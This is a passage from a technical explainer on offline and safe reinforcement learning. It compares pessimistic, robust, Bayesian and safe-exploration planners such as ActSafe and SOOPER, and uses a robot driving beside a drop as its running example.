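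Using a learned model adds an argument for the ban. Under a penalty, the planner weighs predicted gain against predicted uncertainty, and both come from the same model. If the model wrongly predicts a huge gain on the far side of the clay, that gain can outweigh any fixed penalty that doesn't fully offset the error. A ban doesn't depend on the predicted gain, so it fails only when the uncertainty estimate is too low. But under a ban, small errors in that estimate can change which routes are allowed. With a threshold of 0.50, an estimate of 0.49 opens a route and 0.51 closes it, while a penalty would be nearly the same for both. CAP's approach of counting uncertainty against the safety budget is a reasonable compromise, because small errors have small effects until the budget runs out, and predicted reward can't justify exceeding it.

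One planner can combine these methods. The robot's designer could make the edge a hard constraint, allow slack in the margin but never in exchange for reward, count unfamiliar ground against the risk budget, and apply an ordinary penalty for wear.

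## Why assume the worst about unknown states, and when is that a mistake?

Margins, bans and penalties are all based on the assumption that the planner should expect something bad where the model can't predict what will happen. But unknown states can also be better than known ones, and many learning algorithms are designed to assume they are.

Suppose a planner must choose between option A, which succeeded in 60% of 1,000 trials, and option B, which succeeded in 75% of only 4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed success rate after n trials is within √(1.84/n) of the true rate with 95% probability.

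| Option | Trials | Average | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

A pessimist compares the *lower confidence bounds* and picks A. An optimist compares the *upper confidence bounds* and picks B.

### Which mistakes get corrected

Optimism works well if the planner can keep trying options, because trying an overestimated option exposes the error. Suppose B's true rate is 0.40. The optimistic planner needs about 40 more trials before B's upper bound drops below A's, and loses about 8 successes along the way. If B's true rate is 0.75, the optimistic planner gains 150 successes over the next 1,000 trials. The pessimistic planner never tries B, so B's lower bound stays at 0.07 and the underestimate is never corrected.

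With fixed data, the planner chooses only once, so nothing corrects an overestimate. Overestimates are also common when there are many options. If we add 100 options with a true rate of 0.50 and try each four times, each has a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding every time, so about six will have a perfect record. A planner that goes by averages picks one of these and gets 0.50, which is the simplest form of model exploitation. The lower bound for four successes out of four is 0.32, so the pessimistic planner stays with A and gets 0.60.

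The robot beside the drop may have thousands of drives ahead of it, but a fall would end them all. Like a planner with fixed data, it couldn't collect new data to correct that mistake.

### The worst plausible model

A *robust Markov decision process* extends the pessimist's rule to plans with many steps. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the problem as

maximise over policies π the minimum over models P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

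Here 𝒫 is the set of models the designer still considers plausible, and R(π, P) is the expected total reward of policy π if model P is true. This is like planning against an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the worst model in the set. With options A and B, the opponent sets both success rates to their lower bounds, so the planner's best choice is A.

Banning unknown actions is a special case of robust planning. Let 𝒫 be the set of all models that agree with the data wherever data exist and send every other action to a dead end with some reward between −R and R per step. The opponent chooses −R, so an unknown action earns the lowest possible return. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) proves that the common rule of letting the planner consider only actions found in the data solves this robust problem.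 MOReL's HALT state has the same form.

Penalties correspond to a softer version, in which the opponent may choose any model but pays α for each unit of distance from a reference model. If Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) measures the distance, the worst value of the next state is

−α log E[exp(−V/α)] ≈ E[V] − Var[V]/(2α)

where V is the value of the next state under the reference model. The opponent's freedom thus acts as a penalty on variance. Suppose the next state is worth 60 or 40 points with equal probability. At α = 50 the opponent can do little, and the state counts as 49 points. At α = 5 it counts as 43.4, and as α approaches zero it falls to 40, the full worst case.

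The correspondence is looser in practice because the variance in the formula measures randomness in the world, while an ensemble's variance also includes lack of knowledge. Ni and colleagues describe the ensemble's variance as a practical surrogate. MOPO's theorem gives a more direct link, since its penalised value is a lower bound on the policy's value under every model within the assumed error.

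### A separate worst case at every state

Grand-Clément shows that for a general set of models, finding the worst case for even a single policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all such problems in reasonable time. Researchers usually avoid this difficulty by assuming *rectangularity*, which means that the opponent chooses separately at each state, or at each state and action. The planner can then work backwards one state at a time, as in ordinary planning. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the hardness of the general problem as the reason for this practice.

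But letting an opponent choose the model separately at each state can make the worst case worse than under any plausible model. Suppose a bent wheel pulls the robot to one side, and nobody knows which. The robot drives out along the path with the drop on its left and returns with the drop on its right. A leg takes 80 s if the wheel pulls towards the drop, because the robot has to go slowly, and 50 s if it pulls away. The round trip therefore takes 130 s whichever way the wheel pulls. But the opponent can make the wheel pull left on the way out and right on the way back, which takes 160 s. The planner would then prefer a 140 s detour, although the path is faster under both plausible models.

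Grand-Clément gives a mathematical example of the same kind. One unknown number p governs the outcomes at two states, and its worst value is 1 at one state and 0 at the other. If the process is equally likely to start in either state, some policy earns 0.25 on average whatever p is. But if the planner assumes the worst p separately at each state, no policy appears to earn more than 0. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) links the uncertainty across states, and in its experiments this gave a less conservative worst-case estimate than treating each state separately.

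Assuming the worst separately at each state is too conservative because it includes combinations of errors that no single world could produce. It does account for persistent errors, since the same error can occur at every step. By contrast, safety margins that treat errors at successive steps as independent understate the risk from persistent errors.

The standard robust problem also gives the planner no reason to learn. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state worth 1 point and the other to a bad state worth nothing, but the planner doesn't know which is which. The planner faces this choice every second step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy without memory tosses a coin every time and guarantees an expected 24.9 points. A policy that tosses a coin once, remembers the result and then repeats the good action guarantees 49.3.

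The best guarantee falls back to 24.9 if the set also includes every model in which the actions succeed with some probability between 0 and 1. The opponent then makes both actions succeed half the time, which leaves nothing to learn. Grand-Clément proves that some policy without memory is optimal whenever the set is closed and convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and the opponent chooses separately at each state. In this version, finding out which model is true does not improve the planner's guarantee.

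### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed a planner that applies lower confidence bounds to fixed data. Their algorithm handles tasks of H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. It starts at the last step and works backwards. At step h it does the following:

1. For every state and action, estimate from the data the immediate reward plus the value of the next state.
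2. Subtract Γ, a bound on the error of that estimate.
3. Clip the result to between 0 and H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps could earn.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and pass its value on to step h − 1.

The bound Γ has to hold for all states, actions and steps at once, with probability at least 1 − ξ. Exploration algorithms often add a similar term as a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, so Jin and colleagues only had to subtract it instead.

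They also split the loss of any such planner, compared with the best policy, into three parts:

- *Spurious correlation* is the amount by which the planner overestimates its own policy.
- *Intrinsic uncertainty* is the amount by which it underestimates the best policy.
- *Optimisation error* is the estimated value of the best policy's actions minus that of the planner's own choices. It is never positive if the planner always takes the action with the highest estimate.

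The earlier examples show how the parts add up:

| Case | Spurious correlation | Intrinsic uncertainty | Optimisation error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner goes by averages and picks a lucky option (true rate 0.50) instead of A | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| Pessimist picks A, and A is best | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pessimist picks A, but B is best (true rate 0.75) | −0.04 | 0.68 | −0.49 | 0.15 |

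"Spurious correlation" refers to the planner using the same data to estimate each option's value and to choose an option. For an option fixed in advance, overestimates and underestimates cancel on average, but a planner that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick an overestimate.

Pessimism removes this part of the loss. If Γ really bounds the error, no estimate exceeds the truth after the subtraction, so spurious correlation can't be positive. Intrinsic uncertainty remains, and Jin and colleagues prove that

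loss ≤ 2 × (expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path)

If A is the best option, the pessimist's loss is at most 0.09. If B is best, the bound of 1.36 is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1.

The bound depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. In a problem with finitely many states and no randomness, each step of the best route adds a term roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times that step appears in the data. Much of the earlier theory required data on every state and action that any policy could reach. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, rank the usual assumptions and call coverage of a single optimal policy arguably the weakest that still allows accurate learning of the optimal value.

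### What "optimal" means here

Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. For any algorithm, there is a problem and a data set on which its expected loss is at least a constant times the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Their own algorithm matches this bound up to a factor that grows with the number of features, the horizon and a logarithmic term. Their only assumption about the data is that it comes from the environment where the policy will operate.

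The guarantee for pessimism is useful only if the data cover the best route. If that route crosses clay where nobody has driven, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, writes that a learner that explores creates its own coverage, while one with fixed data inherits its coverage and needs pessimism to protect against the gaps. Steier also warns that applying the linear theory to arbitrary neural-network features can produce misleading confidence.

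The result also depends on how one measures loss, and worst-case loss alone is no reason to be pessimistic. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) proves that with a fixed number of trials per option, choosing by lower bounds, averages or upper bounds is nearly optimal in the worst case. All three rules can do badly because of the least-tried option, which an optimist may choose when it is bad and a pessimist may reject when it is good.

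The lower bound of Jin and colleagues instead divides the loss by the uncertainty along the best policy's path, so missing a good option counts more if the data covered it well. Pessimism does well by this measure because it rarely picks a barely tested option over a well-tested one. The measure makes sense if competent people collected the data, because they probably used the best route. If the data come from random or poor driving, the best route may be missing, and the reward-based case for pessimism is much weaker.

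### Averaging over models

A Bayesian planner gives each plausible model a posterior probability and maximises the average reward over all of them. With a uniform prior (before any trials, all success rates are equally likely), B's three successes in four trials give an expected rate of 4/6, or 0.67. That is higher than A's 0.60, so the planner picks B even if it can choose only once. But the choice depends heavily on the prior. The same uniform prior gives an option with four successes in four trials an expected rate of 0.83, so with the 100 extra options the planner would pick one that is really worth 0.50. A better prior would reflect that most of these options are mediocre.

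Averaging also gives the planner a reason to learn. Ni and colleagues built an algorithm on this principle, called NEUBAY, whose policy has a memory, so it can adjust during a task to whichever model seems to be true. They illustrate this with two slot-machine arms. The known arm pays out half the time, and the data contain no pulls of the other. The models in an ensemble trained on these data disagreed roughly ten times as much over the unseen arm as over the known one. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the policy always pulls the known arm, whatever the other one pays. The Bayesian policy tries the unseen arm for a while and then commits to the better one. It did slightly worse than the cautious policy when the unseen arm was worse, and much better when it was better.

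Suppose the policy uses ten of an episode's 100 pulls to try the unseen arm, then chooses the better arm for the rest. If the unseen arm gives a reward 10% of the time, the policy loses 4 points by trying it. If it gives a reward 90% of the time, the policy gains 40.

A learned model of a robot is harder to use in this way, because removing the penalty also removes a defence against model exploitation. Ni and colleagues found that long rollouts partly replace that defence. A short rollout ends with a learned estimate of all future reward, which tends to be too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. The rewards before that point come from the model, which is often more accurate. NEUBAY has an ensemble of 100 networks and uses the same network throughout each rollout.

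NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to decide where a rollout stops. The rollout ends when the ensemble disagrees more than it does anywhere in the data. Unlike MOReL's HALT state, stopping carries no penalty, and a learned estimate supplies the value from there on. On nearly all tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task, whereas many earlier methods stop after 1 to 20. Ending rollouts earlier, at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, lowered the average score on the main group of tasks from 80.1 to 22.5, because the policy had to rely on value estimates that were too high.

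Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 data sets of simulated walking, hand manipulation and maze navigation, and compared it with the best rival on each benchmark that uses a learned model. All of these rivals are conservative methods:

| Benchmark | Data sets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and hopping | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and hopping | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
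| AntMaze navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY achieved the highest average score so far on 7 of the data sets, though only 3 of these gains were statistically significant. It trailed the best rival on every benchmark as a whole, by a wide margin in the mazes. (Choosing the best of many rivals for each benchmark favours the rivals somewhat.) The pattern across data sets is more informative than the averages:

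| Type of data | Data sets where NEUBAY was among the best |
|---|---|
| Low quality | 5 of 11 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 5 of 7 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 3 of 15 |

Conservative methods thus keep their advantage where the data show decent behaviour but little variety.

For a more direct comparison, Ni and colleagues added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. On the D4RL walking and hopping tasks, a small penalty made almost no difference, while a heavy one cut the average score from 80.1 to 57.4. On the four maze data sets where NEUBAY scored above zero, even the small penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. The effect varied greatly between data sets, and on one medium-quality hopping data set the right penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The comparison probably favours the version without a penalty, since the team had tuned the other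 settings for it. They tuned them by running policies in the true environment, as was done for MOReL.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also drops uncertainty penalties and reports better results than leading methods on standard benchmarks. Its algorithm draws models from a posterior, giving more weight to those that agree with its value estimates. It still penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy and limits how much the policy can change in one update. Both this method and NEUBAY therefore still include some caution, but in a different part of the algorithm.

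### Safe behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also affect behaviour in a way that has little to do with estimating rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on recorded data after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true values. In a task where a one-legged robot must hop forward without falling, these policies often did much better than the ones that produced the data, and some beat policies trained with the true reward. The policies trained on false rewards also stayed upright longer than policies that imitated the data, although none of the false rewards encouraged this. Li and colleagues found similar effects with several algorithms on dozens of data sets.

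Their explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect data. They illustrate it with a grid containing lava and a key, which is the goal. Recordings that touched the lava stopped early, while those that reached the key could continue indefinitely. The pessimistic algorithm of Jin and colleagues assumes the worst about whatever comes after a recording ends, so it favors routes with long recordings, which lead to the key. The algorithm solved the task with all three false rewards, while a policy that imitated the data failed.

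In general, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem: maximise the given reward, but never leave the region that the data cover. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct and prove two consequences, assuming that the data cover the best policy:

- The policy is unlikely to leave the covered region, even in the long run. If that region contains only safe states, the policy is therefore safe with high probability, whatever the reward.
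- The policy also performs well on the true task if the data are *positively biased*. This means that every policy that stays within the data and does well by the false reward also does well by the true one.

Suppose the logs for the robot beside the drop come from careful drivers and contain no falls. A pessimistic planner would then tend to stay on the path even if the reward had the wrong sign. But if the logs come from a simulator that keeps recording after a fall, the data cover falling, and pessimism no longer discourages it. Pessimism keeps the planner away from what is missing from the data, so it protects the robot only if the dangers are missing too. Li and colleagues caution that a data set can also be biased against what the user wants, so that even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

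More varied data therefore allow a better policy if the reward is right, but also let a wrong reward do more damage. The finding also complicates comparisons between algorithms, because part of a conservative method's score may come from how people recorded the data. Li and colleagues suggest also training with false rewards to measure that part. The effect of how data were recorded may help explain why conservative methods beat NEUBAY on narrow data of decent quality, although nobody has tested this on those 33 data sets.

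### Average reward and irreversible harm

Arguments for averaging and for pessimism often concern different goals. NEUBAY's scores measure average reward in simulators, where a robot that falls starts again. The loss bound of Jin and colleagues also concerns expected reward, so it doesn't guarantee safety either. Ni and colleagues recommend their method for settings that allow adaptation during use, and suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

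A planner that maximises the average outcome can still be cautious. Suppose crossing the clay saves 20 s, and models with a combined probability of 5% predict that the robot will slide over the edge. The planner crosses only if a fall is less bad than a delay of 380 s, so with a realistic penalty for wrecking the robot, it stays off the clay. A worst-case planner stays off even if a fall is only as bad as a one-second delay, because it ignores the 95% of cases in which the crossing succeeds. Assuming the worst is therefore a poor rule when the possible harm is small, such as scraped paint.

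When harm is severe, it matters whether failures would happen together, which the average risk may not show. Suppose 1 model in 100 predicts that the clay gives way, and the other 99 predict firm ground. The average risk is 1%, which would meet the robot's usual limit. The total risk stays at 1% even over a hundred crossings, because if the clay is firm, the robot can cross it every time. Random wheel slips with a 1% risk per drive would add up to a 63% risk over a hundred drives. But if 1,000 robots rely on the same ensemble and all cross similar clay on the same day, there is a 1% chance of losing all of them. The expected loss is 10 robots, the same as for independent slips, although independent slips would almost never destroy more than 25.

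A designer can treat reward and harm differently by having the planner maximise average reward over the plausible models while keeping the risk of a fall below 1% in every one of them. The robot could then try the unfamiliar grass on the far side of the path, since no plausible model predicts a fall there and the worst outcome is some lost time. It would stay off the clay until it found a way to learn about it without driving onto it.

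## How can a cautious planner still learn?

A robot that always avoids clay never collects the data that could show the clay is firm, but it could fall if it drives onto the clay. *Safe exploration* is the problem of learning while satisfying the safety constraints at every step.

Most solutions combine pessimism about safety with optimism about reward or information. Among the plans that are acceptable in the worst plausible case, the planner picks one that might earn a high reward or provide useful data. This works if safe experience also provides information about nearby situations. For example, driving slowly along the edge of the clay can reveal how much the wheels slip on it.

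### Growing a safe set from a safe start

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which much of the later work builds on. SafeOpt tunes a system's settings by trial and error while keeping a measured score above a safety threshold. The designer must supply at least one setting known to be safe and a limit L on how fast the score can change from one setting to another.

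Suppose the robot has to take a bend beside the drop, and the designer wants to find the highest safe speed. The score is the robot's smallest distance from the edge during the bend, which must not fall below zero. The designer knows that each extra 1 m/s reduces this distance by at most 0.5 m, so L is 0.5. A new speed a counts as safe if some speed z in the safe set satisfies

lower bound on the distance at z − L × |a − z| ≥ 0

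The safe set might then grow as follows:

| Speed tried (m/s) | Lower bound on the distance (m) | Highest speed now certified (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| 1.6 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 0.10 | 2.2 |

The robot tries a speed only after using data from earlier drives to certify it as safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends this rule to several constraints, and a new setting must satisfy all of them.

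For each trial, SafeOpt picks the most uncertain setting among the safe ones that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used a modified SafeOpt to tune a flying robot. It notes that the most uncertain settings usually lie on the boundary of the safe set, so the search explores efficiently.

Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt converges to the best setting it can reach safely, which may not be the best safe setting overall. In one experiment from *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), the true optimum lay outside the region that two SafeOpt-type methods could reach. The paper's own method did better than both when it started with a large enough set of safe settings, but did poorly when that set was small.

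### From settings to policies

SafeOpt works for tuning a few parameters, but a neural-network policy has far too many to search this way. Later methods instead learn a model of the dynamics and use its uncertainty to evaluate whole policies.

An early example is LAMBDA, introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022). It samples several plausible world models and simulates the policy in each. It takes the highest predicted reward and, separately, the highest predicted cost. On six simulated navigation tasks with camera images, LAMBDA was the only method tested whose final policies met the cost limit every time, though it failed to learn one task, pushing a box to a goal. However, its total cost during training was similar to that of the other methods. The paper leaves open how to satisfy the constraints during learning.

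As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, address that question. ActSafe keeps a set of plausible models, which contains every model whose predictions lie within β standard deviations of the mean prediction. After each drive it discards the models that the new data contradict. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost stays within the budget d under the worst remaining model:

maximum over plausible models f of E[C under f] ≤ d

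An invented example shows how this lets the robot learn about clay. Its budget is a 1% risk of falling per drive, and three models are still plausible:

| Route | Risk under model 1 | Risk under model 2 | Risk under model 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete only | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Slowly along the margin of the clay | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Straight across the clay | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

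The crossing is over budget, but the other two routes are allowed. ActSafe begins with an exploration stage that ignores the task and picks the safe policy with the most epistemic uncertainty along its path. Here, that policy goes to the edge of the clay. If the wheels slip less there than model 3 predicts, the planner discards that model, the worst case for the crossing falls to 0.6%, and the route becomes available. If the slip matches model 3, the crossing stays barred, now with evidence that it is too risky.

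A planner that only pursued reward might never drive along the margin, because that route is slow and leads nowhere useful. ActSafe therefore explores for a fixed number of episodes before switching to the real task.

The main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy ActSafe runs is within the cost budget, including those in the exploration stage. After enough episodes, its policy also earns within ε of the best reward available in the region it can reach safely. Halving ε multiplies the number of episodes in the proof by at least 4, and doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by at least 64. The theorem assumes smooth dynamics of limited complexity, normally distributed noise and an initial set of safe policies.

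In simulation, As and colleagues tested a version of ActSafe close to the theory on two balancing tasks, using Gaussian processes and ten episodes of exploration. ActSafe incurred no safety costs during learning, while a variant that relied on the mean model and an exploration method without safety constraints both did. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either because it plans pessimistically.

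For tasks with camera images, ActSafe replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and approximated the worst case with the uncertainty penalty from MOPO. It broke the constraints far less than LAMBDA and other methods did, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. On three navigation tasks that gave a reward only at the goal, it clearly outperformed a version that optimized for reward from the start, and it exceeded the cost limit only once.

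A neural network with random initial weights can't predict which policies are safe, so every method had a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which safety didn't count. That was less than 5% of the data, but a robot beside a real drop would have to do its warm-up in a simulator or on level ground.

### A trusted policy to fall back on

ActSafe can perform arbitrarily badly at the task during its exploration stage, because that stage isn't optimized for the task. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate exploration stage. Its algorithm, SOOPER, requires a *prior policy* that is safe but may be mediocre, such as one that creeps along the far side of the path. A designer can obtain this policy from a simulator or recorded data. The robot tries a new policy and falls back on the prior one before the safety budget runs out.

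At each step t, the new policy proposes an action, and SOOPER checks whether

cost so far + γ^t × Q < d

Here γ is the discount factor, and Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and follows the prior policy from then on. If the check fails, the robot takes the prior policy's action instead. This fallback stays within the cost limit because the previous check already included the cost of following the prior policy. Backup plans in predictive control use the same reasoning, which is applied here to an expected cost.

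Finding the worst plausible model for Q would take too much computation. SOOPER instead simulates the mean model and adds a penalty to the cost of every step:

Q = expected discounted sum of (predicted cost + λ × model uncertainty)

Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends within 0.2 m of the edge, with a budget of 10 and γ = 0.99. After 20 steps it has used up 4, and γ^20 is 0.82. Two possible actions have the same predicted cost:

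| Proposed action | Predicted future cost | Uncertainty penalty | Cost so far + 0.82 × Q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the concrete | 3 | 1 | 4 + 3.3 = 7.3 | Allowed |
| Turn onto the clay | 3 | 6 | 4 + 7.4 = 11.4 | Prior policy takes over |

If later data reduce the penalty for the clay from 6 to 3, the total falls to 8.9 and the robot may go there. As in CAP, the penalty is added to the safety cost rather than subtracted from the reward, so it enforces a hard budget. CAP's policy has to fit the budget from start to finish, but SOOPER can try a policy that would exceed the budget if followed to the end, because the robot abandons it before that happens.

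The proof requires a very large λ. With costs of up to 1 per step, four state variables, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a confidence factor β of 2, λ comes to about 5,900. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at a single step would use up more than half of the robot's budget. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treat λ as an adjustable setting. On a task where a cart swings up a pole, higher values made SOOPER meet the constraint more consistently, and lower values earned more reward.

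SOOPER trains the new policy in simulated rollouts that end wherever the check would fail. The final reward is then a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy, used as a fallback, would earn from there. MOReL's HALT state penalizes the planner for entering unknown territory, whereas SOOPER gives it the estimated value of the fallback. The planner therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely do better. The training reward also includes a bonus for model uncertainty, so uncertainty encourages exploration through the reward and limits it through the cost.

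Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. They also bound the *regret*, which is the total reward lost over N episodes compared with the best policy that meets the budget. The bound is proportional to

Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If Γ barely grows, a hundred times as many episodes increase the total loss only tenfold, so the average loss per episode falls by a factor of ten. But the bound shows that the average loss shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N. Very smooth dynamics meet this condition, while rougher ones may not.

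In simulation, the prior policies were trained with somewhat inaccurate dynamics, and SOOPER continued learning with the correct ones. It stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks, and no other method that stayed within the limit clearly outperformed it. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, it roughly doubled the prior policy's reward while meeting the constraint throughout training, on average over five repetitions. It also improved safely on a prior policy trained from about ten minutes of recorded driving.

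The prior policy contributes skill as well as safety. In a navigation task with a smaller goal than the one the prior policy was trained on, SOOPER succeeded when the new policy started as a copy of the prior policy. When the new policy started from scratch and used the prior policy only as a fallback, it failed to learn the task within 200 episodes.

ActSafe and SOOPER guarantee a limit on the expected cost of each episode, so the permitted harm adds up across episodes. If a fall has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, the guarantee allows an average of two falls in 200 training drives. The race-car experiment weighted collisions by their energy, which suits a car that can survive a bump. For the robot beside the drop, the designer would need a far smaller budget or a cost for near misses.

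### A way back under every model

Both methods also learn in episodes, and someone returns the robot to its starting point after each one. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for these resets. As in SafeMPC, every plan has to respect the constraints and end in a known safe set, here under every plausible model and every disturbance up to a known maximum. The robot can collect data along the way and make a new plan from wherever it is without returning to the safe set, as long as the new plan also leads back there.

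Prajapat and colleagues show that a planner can collect useful data even if its model is too inaccurate to guarantee that the robot reaches the intended state. The planner picks a plan that would reach an uncertain state under at least one plausible model. If the robot ends up close to that state, it collects the intended data. If it ends up far away, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the route, and the data from there are informative too.

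What counts as "far away" depends on how quickly errors grow. If a deviation can grow by 20% per step, equal small errors at each step can accumulate to 26 times the size of one error after 10 steps and 187 times after 20. Long plans therefore need a very accurate model. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends exponentially on the planning horizon when deviations grow this way.

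With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never breaks a constraint, and after a finite time it has learned enough to certify the safe policies it can reach, up to a small tolerance. Because δ covers the entire operation, the risk doesn't add up from drive to drive, as it would with a budget per episode. But the planner can't discover safe policies that are cut off from the ones it knows. If the only way to a firm track is across ground that might collapse, the robot will never learn that the track is firm.

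The practical algorithm, SageDynX, learns only as much as the task requires. It compares the best reward that any plausible model allows with the reward it can guarantee, and stops exploring when the two are close. In simulated drone flight and car racing, it lost about a tenth as much performance as either a planner that did not learn or one that explored before pursuing the task. The second planner resembles ActSafe without resets. A control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds to compute, fast enough for real-time use.

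| | ActSafe | SOOPER | SageDynX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit covers | Expected cost of each episode | Expected cost of each episode | Every state the robot passes through |
| Known to be safe at the start | A set of policies | One prior policy | A set of states |
| When it explores | Before the task | During the task | During the task |
| Resets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests on hardware | No | Race car | No |

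### Seeking ignorance and avoiding chance

RAZER, the planner in *Mind the Uncertainty*, adds a bonus to a plan's score for epistemic uncertainty and subtracts a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty. A separate safety constraint accounts for both. If the predicted probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a threshold, the plan incurs a large extra penalty.

A planner with a bonus for total uncertainty could return to a windy bridge forever, because the wind never becomes predictable. If the bonus covers only epistemic uncertainty, the planner stops seeking out the bridge once it has learned how strong the wind is. The penalty for aleatoric uncertainty remains for as long as the wind blows.

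The paper tests this in a simulated maze with three bridges over lava. The shortest is exposed to random gusts, another has no walls, and the longest has walls on both sides. PETS, which averages over its predictions, settled on one route while learning and explored little else. RAZER explored much more of the maze. Using a model trained on RAZER's data, PETS reached the goal in only 58% of 50 runs because it sometimes took the windy bridge. RAZER's penalty raised the success rate to up to 96%, although a very large penalty made the agent move too slowly.

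This approach suits a simulator, or a robot whose mistakes do little harm. Near the drop, it can reverse the designer's priorities. Suppose the models predict a random scatter of 0.20 m on gravel and disagree by 0.01 m, while on wet clay they predict a scatter of 0.05 m and disagree by 0.20 m. With equal weights, gravel loses 0.19 points per step and clay gains 0.15, so the planner heads for the clay. UNISafe's filter would reject the clay and accept the gravel.

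ActSafe and SOOPER also reward epistemic uncertainty, so the bonus alone isn't the problem. They differ from RAZER in how they constrain risk. RAZER estimates risk from the pooled predictions of all its models, which can hide a high risk predicted by only a few of them. If nine models predict a 0.1% risk and one predicts 5%, the average is about 0.6%, and the plan passes a 1% limit. ActSafe would use the 5% and reject the plan. Rewarding uncertainty is therefore reasonable if a strict worst-case constraint limits where the planner can explore, or if the robot can survive a mistake.

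### What the guarantees take for granted

All of these methods need the designer to supply a safe start, because without data or prior knowledge a planner has no basis for classifying any action as safe. For the robot, a plausible start is driving slowly down the middle of dry concrete. A prior policy from a simulator is safe only if the simulator's range of possible dynamics includes the real ones.

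The smoothness assumption is harder to justify. On the bend beside the drop, the designer assumed that each extra 1 m/s reduces the robot's distance from the edge by at most 0.5 m. If the true figure is 1 m, the first step from 1.0 to 1.6 m/s could put the robot 0.3 m beyond the edge. If the designer cautiously assumes 10 m, the planner can certify an increase of only 0.03 m/s from the first drives, and measurement noise may soon stop the search.

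The theorems for ActSafe, SOOPER and SageDynX also need a bound B on the complexity of the unknown dynamics, measured by their norm in a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (the family of functions associated with the chosen Gaussian process). A larger B widens the confidence band around the model's predictions. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that designers currently have no way to derive such a bound from reasonable prior knowledge in practical problems. A bound that is too low can easily lead to safety violations, and one that is too high can leave the search stuck. Many implementations replace the theoretical confidence band with a rule of thumb. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) points out that this forfeits the guarantee, and concludes that SafeOpt-type algorithms can't ensure safety in practice as long as they depend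 on B.

One proposed solution is to base safety only on L and a bound on the noise, which engineers may find easier to judge. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that L is about as hard to estimate as B, and instead estimates B from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. But any such proof has to assume something about the unexplored region, since data from firm ground can't rule out a sudden change further on. This matters most for hazards with a threshold, such as clay that holds at the margin but collapses a metre further in. The robot would get no warning of the collapse, and a smoothness assumption that allowed for it would also keep the robot from going near it.

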